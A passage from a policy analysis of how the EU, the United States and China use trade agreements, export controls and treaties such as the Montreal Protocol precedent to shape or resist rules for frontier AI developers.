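Even the United States has changed its rules to get an EU adequacy decision, which allows personal data to be transferred from the EU. After the EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, President Biden signed an executive order in 2022 that limited how American intelligence agencies use Europeans' data and gave Europeans a way to complain. The Commission issued its decision in July 2023, covering companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. This is probably the best evidence that conditional access can change American policy,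 although a later president can revoke the order, and American companies were lobbying for a new arrangement.

The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable leverage, since a developer has to meet the same duties in Europe whether or not its own country passes a similar law. Article 39 does allow the EU to accept foreign testing bodies under an agreement with their country, but it concerns the assessment of high-risk systems, not frontier models.

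The EU could offer a reward, for instance by letting the AI Office accept safety tests that another government's institute had checked. A Californian developer could then go through one evaluation for two markets. That would save the developer some money, but the benefit is much smaller than the one Japan got from the free movement of data.

### What trade agreements ask for

The EU has agreed digital trade rules with the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Japan and Singapore, among others. The rules mostly restrict governments, which may not require a company to store its data locally or disclose its source code as a condition of market access. The source code rule could easily have hindered AI supervision, so the EU's texts let regulators and courts see code when they need to. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and Britain mentions emerging technologies as a subject for information exchange.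 None of these provisions obliges a partner to regulate AI.

A trade agreement could include obligations on AI rules, since the EU's 2010 agreement with South Korea included them on labour rights. South Korea promised to respect freedom of association and to work towards ratifying the main international labour conventions. The EU complained that it had done neither properly. In January 2021 a panel of experts found that parts of Korean trade union law were inconsistent with the promise. South Korea ratified three more conventions that spring. The panel could not authorise sanctions, but its finding still had some effect, though the Korean government had sent the conventions to the assembly before the panel ruled.

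An AI clause along the same lines might require a partner to keep a law on testing frontier models and not weaken it to attract investment. Both sides would have to agree to it, and the United States is asking its partners for something close to the opposite. All ten of its recent reciprocal trade agreements commit the partner not to discriminate against American digital services, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements*, a guide from the technology industry group CCIA.

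### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The strongest precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined it.

Its drafters worried that a country could stay out, keep producing CFCs and sell them to everyone else. Article 4 deals with this by restricting trade with outsiders. The text in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the steps for the first group of chemicals:

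- From January 1, 1990, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from states outside the treaty.
- From January 1, 1993, they also had to ban exports to those states.
- Members had to draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from outsiders too.
- They had to consider whether to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

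Members must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies for such exports to outsiders.

Two further provisions made the ban fairer and longer-lasting. An outside state that could show it was complying fully with the limits could ask the members to exempt it, so the ban depended more on whether a country complied than on whether it had signed. UNEP lists a separate decision on whether this applied to Colombia. And when members add a new chemical to the treaty, any state that has not accepted the new limits counts as an outsider for that chemical. The Council of Europe's AI convention has nothing like this, so a state could ignore a later protocol on frontier models without penalty.

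The trade ban suited CFCs unusually well. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. The treaty could not take effect until countries that used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had joined, so its members made up most of the market from the start. DuPont and its competitors were developing substitutes, and a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators. Customs officers could check the labels on cylinders and have the contents tested. Smugglers brought a good deal of CFC into the United States in the 1990s, but legal trade with outsiders became very difficult.

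It's hard to say how much the ban achieved by itself, because the threat of losing trade came at about the same time as an offer of money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs.

The Montreal Protocol members' experience with products made with CFCs is discouraging for AI. They addressed these products in a 1993 decision catalogued by UNEP, and the treaty still has no list of them. One difficulty is that a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent looks the same as any other.

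| What members would refuse to trade | Few producers? | Could buyers find substitutes? | Could customs check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and products containing them | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Yes |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Only slower ones | Yes, though a company can rent chips that stay abroad |
| Access to a frontier model over the internet | Yes | Weaker models | No, because nothing passes through customs |
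| Goods that a company designed or made with an AI model | No | Often | No, because the goods show no trace of it |

### Certifying countries

A group of academics and researchers, two of them from Microsoft, proposed something similar for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would trade AI freely with each other and restrict trade with the rest.

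The design for conditional market access comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government supervises its airlines but cannot punish anyone. National regulators do the enforcing. If the American regulator finds that a country's supervision falls short of the international standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. A government that wants its national airline to fly to New York therefore has a reason to hire competent inspectors.

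For AI, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for the most capable models.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The new organization audits the country and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of AI products if any part of the supply chain runs through an uncertified country. They also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
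5. A country that doesn't enforce these bans loses its own certificate.

The last step of the proposal is clever because a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing the ban. Governments are often reluctant to punish a trading partner, since each would rather leave the cost to others. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this design also has a weakness, because if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

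The inspectors would mainly examine governments, checking that each had passed the required laws and could enforce them reliably. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, audits countries this way and scores them on 11 practical results as well as on their laws.

The national regulator would do the technical work. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would issue three kinds of licence:

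- For models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, the developer would report in advance on its training methods, data and hardware. The regulator would be able to check that the training really ran on that hardware, and would control who gets access to the finished model.
- AI companies that train such models would have to show that their systems are secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
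- Data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip they bought, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve companies without a licence.

International staff would not normally see a model or its weights, because governments fear that rivals would use inspections to steal them. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to inspect its companies directly.

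The United States would fail this test today, since it has no federal licensing of AI. The EU would probably fail it too, because the AI Act requires no licence for a model, a developer or a data center. The EU would have to tighten its own law before it could refuse American models on these terms.

The evidence that such systems work is mixed. Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. Better engines, radar and pilot training must explain much of that improvement. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This shows that governments change their laws under this kind of pressure, but the report concedes that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

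Supporters of conditional market access also rely on a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may choose such enforcement for problems they already agree on, so the finding doesn't prove that adding a trade ban would make an unpopular treaty work.

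The EU already makes access to its fish market conditional on how other countries regulate fishing. Since 2010 it has been able to warn a country that fails to control illegal fishing, and then ban imports of fish caught by that country's boats. South Korea received a warning in 2013, toughened its fishing law and began tracking its boats more closely, and the Commission withdrew the warning in 2015. Thailand received one in 2015 and overhauled its law before the Commission lifted it in 2019. In both cases the EU, acting alone, got a foreign government to regulate its own companies. But the EU is one of the world's biggest buyers of fish and can get it from many countries.

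### Would world trade law allow it?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids its members to treat a product from one member worse than a similar product from another, or worse than a domestic one. A ban on models from uncertified countries would do that, so it would have to fit one of the WTO's exceptions.

Trager and colleagues think market access could be made conditional on another state's AI rules. The WTO agreements on goods and services both allow measures necessary to protect life or health, if these do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels have looked at how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

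Preventing mass deaths would count as an important aim. The last question would be much harder for the EU, because the AI Act is itself a less restrictive alternative and already lets the Commission take a model off the market. The EU would have to explain why it also needed to penalise companies for what their governments had failed to do. It could reply that only a home government can inspect a laboratory before a model is released. That is a reasonable point, because the Act's reach over unreleased models is uncertain.

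A WTO dispute over shrimp shows how judges might treat such a condition. The United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly. It had demanded that other countries adopt essentially the American programme, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country was not certified. The United States then accepted comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the judges allowed the revised rules.

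An EU ban would have the same flaw as the first shrimp law if it shut out Anthropic only because the US government had no certificate, even though the company had passed every European test. The EU could reduce this risk by admitting individual companies that comply, much as the ozone treaty can exempt outside states. But that would largely restore the AI Act's present approach and remove most of the pressure on the US government.

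The WTO's rules on technical standards also favour measures based on international standards. Trager and colleagues assume that their new organization would write those standards. A regional EU standard would carry less weight.

They also cite the security exceptions, which let a government take action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in matters of nuclear materials, arms supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel held in 2019 that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A general worry about AI risk might not qualify.

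WTO law may not settle the question in practice. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved. American retaliation would be a greater risk to the EU than a ruling against it.

### Could Europe afford to refuse American models?

A trade ban works as a threat only if it would hurt the other side more than the country imposing it. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol stood to lose suppliers and customers, while its members lost very little. If the EU banned American models, American developers would lose a large market, but European companies and hospitals would lose the strongest models available. Mistral's models trail the leading American ones, and the best Chinese models would also come from an uncertified country.

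Mistral and Europe's planned computing centers need advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs in California. The US government already uses export controls on both chips and models, and it could respond to a European ban by restricting either.

Europe's strength is in the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. This is the closest parallel in AI to the ozone case, because there is only one producer and the machines weigh many tons, so they can't cross a border unnoticed. But the machines have no substitute, so a ban would seriously harm ASML's customers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose chips European developers also use. It would also work slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they already have. The machines contain American parts, which gives the US government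 a say over where they go.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of willing countries and adding others later. A group made up of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control much of the chip supply chain and could, in theory, make access to it conditional on AI rules. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine them using chips to pressure it. The Montreal Protocol's members did not face this problem, because the United States, then the largest producer of CFCs, was among the first to ratify it.

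## How does the United States use trade to resist or shape foreign AI rules?

The United States also sets conditions on access to its market, mostly to protect American technology companies from foreign rules. Since October 2025 it has signed trade agreements in which partners promise not to discriminate against those companies. It has refused to lower steel tariffs while the EU enforces its digital laws. It can also apply pressure by stopping American companies from selling chips or AI models abroad.

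### Ten trade agreements

The United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Malaysia on October 26, 2025. By August 2026, CCIA counted ten such agreements, the other nine with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. The United States also has looser frameworks with the EU, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which CCIA treats as groundwork for later negotiations rather than binding commitments.

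A post on a trade law blog, *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, compares nine of the agreements (all but Jordan's). In all nine, the partner promises not to impose digital services taxes (taxes on the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users) that discriminate against American companies. The partner also promises not to discriminate against American digital services or products, although Bangladesh's promise covers only products.

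The agreements differ most on what happens if a partner wants to sign a digital trade agreement with somebody else.

| Partner | Before or after a digital trade agreement with another country |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Cambodia | Must consult the United States first, if the other country "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" |
| Indonesia | Must "communicate" with the United States first, on the same test |
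| Bangladesh | The United States may end the deal and restore its tariffs if consultations fail |
| Guatemala | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with "certain countries" |
| Taiwan | The United States may do the same if the agreement is with a "covered nation" |
| Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador | No clause |

The blog post attributes these clauses mainly to American worries about China. Taiwan's clause can't apply to the EU, because American law defines the covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The clauses for Malaysia and Guatemala are worded broadly enough to include a digital agreement with the EU, but nobody has tested that reading.

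A signed agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. The delay after notification ranges from none for Cambodia to 90 days for Indonesia. It isn't clear how many of the ten are in force.

### What Malaysia could still require of an AI developer

The main text of the *Malaysia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) never mentions AI. CCIA's guide to the digital provisions of all ten agreements has headings for topics such as platform regulation, data flows and source code, but none for AI. The general clauses could still affect an AI law.

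If Malaysia passed a law like the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models would have to test them for severe risks, and a Malaysian regulator could examine the models.

The tax clause would matter only if Malaysia funded its regulator with a levy that fell on American companies. The clause on digital services (Article 3.2) is the more likely ground for a complaint. A threshold of 10^25 computing operations would formally treat every company alike, but most of the companies above it would be American. The tax clause forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", while Article 3.2 says only "discriminate", so Malaysia could argue that a neutral threshold is allowed under Article 3.2. A footnote also confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. According to the blog post, the similar clauses in seven other agreements have no such footnote, but the difference probably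 matters little.

Article 3.4 of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States bars Malaysia from making an American company hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Regulators may still demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. A model's weights are not source code but probably count as proprietary knowledge, which the exception doesn't mention. A Malaysian regulator might therefore have a clearer right to read a developer's code than to test the weights, even though testing the weights would reveal far more about what the model can do. A rule requiring every developer to submit its weights before release would be even harder to defend.

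Malaysia has given up more on physical products. In the annexes, published in the White House's *Tariff Schedule of Malaysia*, it agrees to accept US Food and Drug Administration approval as sufficient evidence that an American medical device meets Malaysian requirements. Malaysia would therefore have little room to require its own AI test before an American scanner that uses AI to find tumours went on sale.

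Malaysia could probably join the Council of Europe's AI convention without consulting the United States, because the convention is a human rights treaty and Article 3.3 of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States covers digital trade agreements. The ASEAN digital pact that Malaysia signed in November 2026 is more likely to fall under Article 3.3. It includes rules on AI, but Malaysia would have had to consult only if its partners threatened essential American interests, and the article doesn't specify who decides that.

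The agreement between the United States and Malaysia has no court or panel to settle disputes. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken a promise, it should consult Malaysia where practicable, and can then act under American law. It also keeps the right to impose new tariffs in response to unfair trade practices or for national security. Malaysia has the same rights, but the Malaysian market matters much less to American companies than the American market does to Malaysia.

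In return, the United States promised to cap its additional tariff on Malaysian goods at 19%. That tariff lost its legal basis four months later.

### What the Supreme Court changed

President Trump imposed the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 under a 1977 emergency powers law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources* that the law did not authorise them. In its agreements with Guatemala and Bangladesh, the United States threatens to restore those same tariffs, a threat it could no longer lawfully carry out, according to the blog post.

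The government could still use other laws. The 50% duties on steel and aluminium rest on a national security statute that the ruling didn't affect. Trump also imposed a temporary 10% tax on imports from around the world. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that when this tax expired in July 2026, Trump replaced it with tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. These tariffs covered more than 60 countries, which the White House accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

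Section 301 lets the United States retaliate against foreign practices that it judges unfair to American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates trade deals, runs the cases:

1. USTR opens an investigation, at a company's request or on its own initiative, and must ask the other government for consultations.
2. It collects written comments and usually holds a hearing. In a 2026 case it published its notice on June 18, took comments until August 10 and held the hearing on September 22.
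3. It decides whether the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts American commerce.
4. If so, it proposes a response, takes more comments and acts.

White & Case's *US Trade Representative Initiates Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax* quotes the Section 301 legal test, under which a foreign practice can be unreasonable even if it violates no American rights under international law. However, USTR cannot act alone on a matter that a trade agreement already covers, such as the agreements of the World Trade Organization.

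The United States can respond with tariffs, or with fees or restrictions on foreign services. The US Trade Representative both investigates the complaint and rules on it, at the president's direction, so a foreign government can't expect a neutral judgement.

The ruling has therefore made American tariff threats slower to carry out. In 2025 the president could announce a tariff and collect it within days. A Section 301 tariff normally takes months, which gives the other country warning. It is also harder to overturn, because Congress clearly gave the president the power to impose it.

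### The dispute with the EU

The EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July 2025 and published a joint statement on August 21. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge online companies fees for using telecoms networks. The statement did not commit the EU to change the AI Act or the two laws the US government objects to most, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA restricts how the largest online platforms treat competitors and users.

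After the July trade deal with the EU, the US government asked for more. On November 24, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered the EU "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, answered the same day that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The law firm Steptoe writes that the EU regards the American demand as a violation of the July deal.

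In December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened European companies by name, including DHL, SAP, Siemens, Spotify, Capgemini and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* and Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). USTR said American law allowed it to charge fees on foreign services or restrict them, and that it would take a similar approach to other countries that followed an "EU-style strategy". This is the most direct American threat against governments that copy European law, although USTR was talking about digital rules in general, not AI rules specifically.

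In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States and the EU were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", as quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered a "digital dialogue" but told Euronews (2026) that the EU could not give away anything concerning its legislation. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

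In July, members of the US House of Representatives asked Trump to open a Section 301 case on the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On July 23 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. USTR complained of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). The next day Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation, said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff.

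The announcement did not itself open a case. As of July 27, USTR had not published a notice or defined the scope, according to TrendForce (2026), and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. In October the US government kept up the pressure by repeating that it would not lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

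USTR did act against the EU in another Section 301 case, over excess manufacturing capacity. In November 2026 it found the practices of 14 economies unreasonable, according to USTR (2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and is taking comments until January 5, 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal, so USTR may mainly want to give the old tariff a stronger legal basis. The case isn't about digital rules, but it gives the government another tariff it could offer to lower in exchange for changes to those rules.

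### Is the AI Act a target?

The AI Act is not formally a target of US trade action, because there is no formal case with a defined scope. Trump complained about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, and the members of Congress asked about the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. TrendForce noted in July that the investigation might stay limited to the Google fine or expand to other EU digital rules. Those could include the AI Act, most obviously if the European Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

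In July 2025, USTR opened a Section 301 case against Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments, along with unrelated subjects such as ethanol and deforestation (USTR, 2025). A case that broad could easily include an AI law. By November 2026, USTR was consulting on changes to the measures it had taken against Brazil.

ITIF argues that the DMA discriminates in practice. The law applies to "gatekeepers", companies above certain size and user thresholds, and five of the seven companies it covers are American. ITIF thinks the EU first chose which companies it wanted to cover, then wrote the criteria to fit them. In a March 2026 article, ITIF also argues that promises in trade agreements are too weak, because countries that have promised not to discriminate keep proposing discriminatory rules. It wants USTR to use Section 301 to enforce those promises. After Trump's announcement,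 ITIF predicted selective retaliation, such as tariffs on luxury goods or a special tax on some EU companies, because blanket tariffs would hurt American producers.

The Commission replies that its laws apply to anyone who sells in Europe and meets the thresholds. Gatekeepers include TikTok's Chinese owner and Booking, a Dutch company. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the Associated Press that gatekeepers must ensure a level playing field for other businesses.

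Both descriptions are accurate. Any law that applies only to the biggest online platforms will apply mostly to American companies. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether one judges the law by its effects or its purpose. According to the blog post on the trade agreements, the agreements leave the same question open. ITIF would need evidence that the EU picked its thresholds to spare a European competitor, and the inclusion of Booking makes that harder to show.

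The discrimination argument would be weaker against the AI Act. Its duties for the most capable models apply automatically above a computing threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The Commission can also designate other models, partly based on how many EU users they have, but this power covers European models too. Mistral has signed the same Code of Practice as OpenAI and Google. USTR would also find it awkward to call the Act's core duties unreasonable when California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports from the same companies. But the Trump administration objects to California's law as well, and Section 301 doesn't require proof of discrimination if USTR finds a practice unreasonable.

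### Withholding models

The United States can also restrict exports of its companies' AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

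Customers in Europe lost the models for 19 days. GovAI's count of delayed releases in Europe, which ends in May, doesn't include this interruption. Most of the delays in that count were related to European law, but this one was not. The AI Act didn't help those customers because it lets the Commission take a model off the European market but doesn't let it make a company supply one, least of all against an order from the company's own government.

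There is no evidence that the Commerce Department wanted to influence the AI Act, or that anyone in Washington offered to restore access to the models if Europe changed its rules. But the order showed foreign governments how quickly they could lose access, as the Korean official who warned in August about another export restriction recognized.

Around the same time, a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the framework a licensing system in practice, since the government had just shown that it could pull a model from sale. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

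This constrains OpenAI and Anthropic more than anything the AI Office has done so far. It is also much less predictable, because the government has published no standard that a model must meet. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

### Can an export licence carry a safety condition?

In principle, the United States could use export licences to shape foreign AI rules, because a government that issues a licence can attach terms to it. The clearest precedent is nuclear power. Under American law, a country without nuclear weapons that wants to buy an American reactor must accept international inspections of all its nuclear activities, including reactors that the United States had no part in building.

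For AI chips, the conditions so far concern security and who uses the chips:

- The Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have let trusted data center companies buy large numbers of chips abroad if they met security standards. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before most of it took effect.
- In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to the state-backed companies G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.
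- In the August 2025 joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would help such exports along once the requirements were in place.
- Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

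None of these conditions requires anyone to test a model. A data center in Malaysia could meet all of them and rent its chips to a developer that had never tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

The Commerce Department could add such a term to the same licences. It could let a data center abroad buy the chips only if any customer who trains a model above a certain size publishes a safety framework and lets outside evaluators test the model. This would resemble the data center licences Trager and colleagues proposed. The US government has no comparable requirement for developers at home, though, so it would be asking more of a company in Johor than of one in San Francisco. The threat of withholding chips would also work only on buyers who couldn't get good enough chips elsewhere.

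Trade agreements could extend these controls into other countries' law. In Article 5.2 of its agreement with the United States, Malaysia promises to align with all unilateral U.S. export controls in force and to stop Malaysian companies from undermining them. The United States may take this cooperation into account when it applies its export rules to Malaysia. Malaysia would therefore have to help enforce American chip policy, even though the agreement has no AI safety provisions. If "in force" includes controls that the United States adds later, Malaysia has also promised to follow rules it hasn't seen. This is an unusually strong way to spread rules, because the partner has to act through its own domestic regulation. The United States would write the rules, and they would not restrain American developers.

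### Has any AI rule changed?

American pressure has produced several documented concessions on digital policy. The link to AI rules rests on inference.

| Change | Evidence that American pressure caused it | Does it affect AI rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 | Strong: Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it to restart them | No |
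| The EU confirmed in August 2025 that it would not adopt network fees | Strong: it is in the joint statement | No |
| Cambodia promised not to introduce a digital competition regime that unreasonably restricts American commerce | Strong: it is in the agreement | Only indirectly |
| South Korea promised in November 2025 to avoid unnecessary barriers for American companies in its digital laws | Strong, but the promise is not binding | Possibly, if it covers the AI Basic Act |
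| South Korea offered a grace period on AI fines | Weak: the ministry announced it two months before that promise, and Korean politicians had asked for a delay | Yes |
| The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems | Weak: the timing fits, but European companies wanted it too | Yes |

The EU's delay of its AI rules is the most important case. The Commission proposed the delay as part of a package on November 19, 2025, five days before Lutnick and Greer came to Brussels to set out their conditions for lower steel tariffs. Eunews (2025) described the package as already a gesture to American multinationals. The Commission may well have hoped the package would help in the trade talks.

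However, in July 2025, before that visit, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were also late. The letter and the late standards could explain the delay without any American pressure.

The content of the amendment also counts against the American explanation. If the Commission had wanted to please the US government, the obvious duties to postpone were those for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to press reports, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code three months later, and the July 2026 amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose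 models.

Pressure is harder to detect when it makes a regulator cautious. The Google fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's revenue, while the DMA allows up to 10%. The Commission might have kept the fine small to avoid a trade war, but its first DMA fines, on Apple and Meta in 2025, were small too. Officials who hesitate to open a case don't announce their reasons, so the lack of a documented concession on AI is only modest evidence that the threats have failed.

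The Commission sent its first formal requests to AI developers a month after Trump announced the investigation, and by all accounts it has continued. Its next decision, whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, is a harder test because it may come while USTR is still deciding on the 15% tariff. The steel and aluminium duties already reach 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

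## What could bind developers in China?

American threats may make the Commission hesitate to act against OpenAI and Anthropic, but the leading Chinese developers are hard to regulate for other reasons. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have not signed the EU's Code of Practice, and they publish some of their best models as files that anyone can download and run.

### Treaties, and an organisation in Shanghai

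China can't sign the Council of Europe's AI convention and could join later only if invited. It has never joined the Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime either.

The Chinese government prefers to work through the United Nations, where it helps draft agreements. It backed the UN Cybercrime Convention, which does not require AI developers to do any testing. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their own AI.

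China has also agreed directly with the United States to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The governments might use the channel to warn each other about an escaped model, but it doesn't impose any duty on companies.

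China's most ambitious move is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026, in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States, Britain and the EU member states did not sign.

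Fudan University (2026) reported that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31, bringing the number of signatories to 36. Joining doesn't prevent a state from also signing the Council of Europe's AI convention, as Georgia has.

WAICO's aims are broad. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, wider access to AI, and safe and trustworthy AI. None of these aims obliges a government to test or license anything. WAICO could still write a standard that the Chinese government would accept, because China has been a member from the start. But no other member is home to a leading frontier developer, so none could offer to restrain such a developer in exchange for China doing the same.

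### Chinese developers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to Alibaba, as it does to OpenAI, if Alibaba places a model on the EU market, which it seems to be doing. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* ("The EU's 'conditional need'"; 张, 2026), which also reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to a DeepSeek model.

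| Step under EU law | Chinese model developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sign the Code of Practice | None has |
| Sign the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content | None has; the computer maker Lenovo is the only Chinese company reported as a signatory |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No public sign of one, though a company need not announce it |
| Receive a formal information request | No public sign of one; press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic |

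In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories to the full Code. About 190 companies, even Meta, have signed the labelling code.

The Commission has said that its information requests went to providers around the world. It has not named the 30 or more companies it wrote to about copyright, and some could be Chinese. The lack of public reports of requests to Chinese developers is therefore weak evidence that they received none. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected providers to have appointed a representative by August 2026, so a Chinese developer without one would be an easy first case.

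Zhang thinks Chinese companies are caught between two governments. If they sign European codes and push their models in Europe, they may prompt Beijing to restrict what leaves the country. If they don't sign, they face closer scrutiny in Europe and lose any say over the rules. Zhang is guessing about motives, but foreign rules do seem to be a burden. Gu Zhaoqin, a Chinese lawyer, said compliance is often the first major obstacle for Chinese AI companies abroad, ahead of technology, according to Yicai's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global*.

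The EU has much more leverage over some Chinese developers than others. Alibaba has business to lose in Europe because it sells cloud computing there and owns the shopping site AliExpress, which made binding commitments to the Commission under the Digital Services Act in 2025. DeepSeek has little in Europe that a regulator could seize, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an EU fine. Chinese law also forbids companies to give foreign enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval, so even a company willing to cooperate might need Beijing's permission before answering the AI Office.

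### What Italy did about DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy tested whether European law could bind the Chinese developer DeepSeek, days after its chatbot became a worldwide success. Italy used data protection law because the AI Act's duties for models had not yet taken effect.

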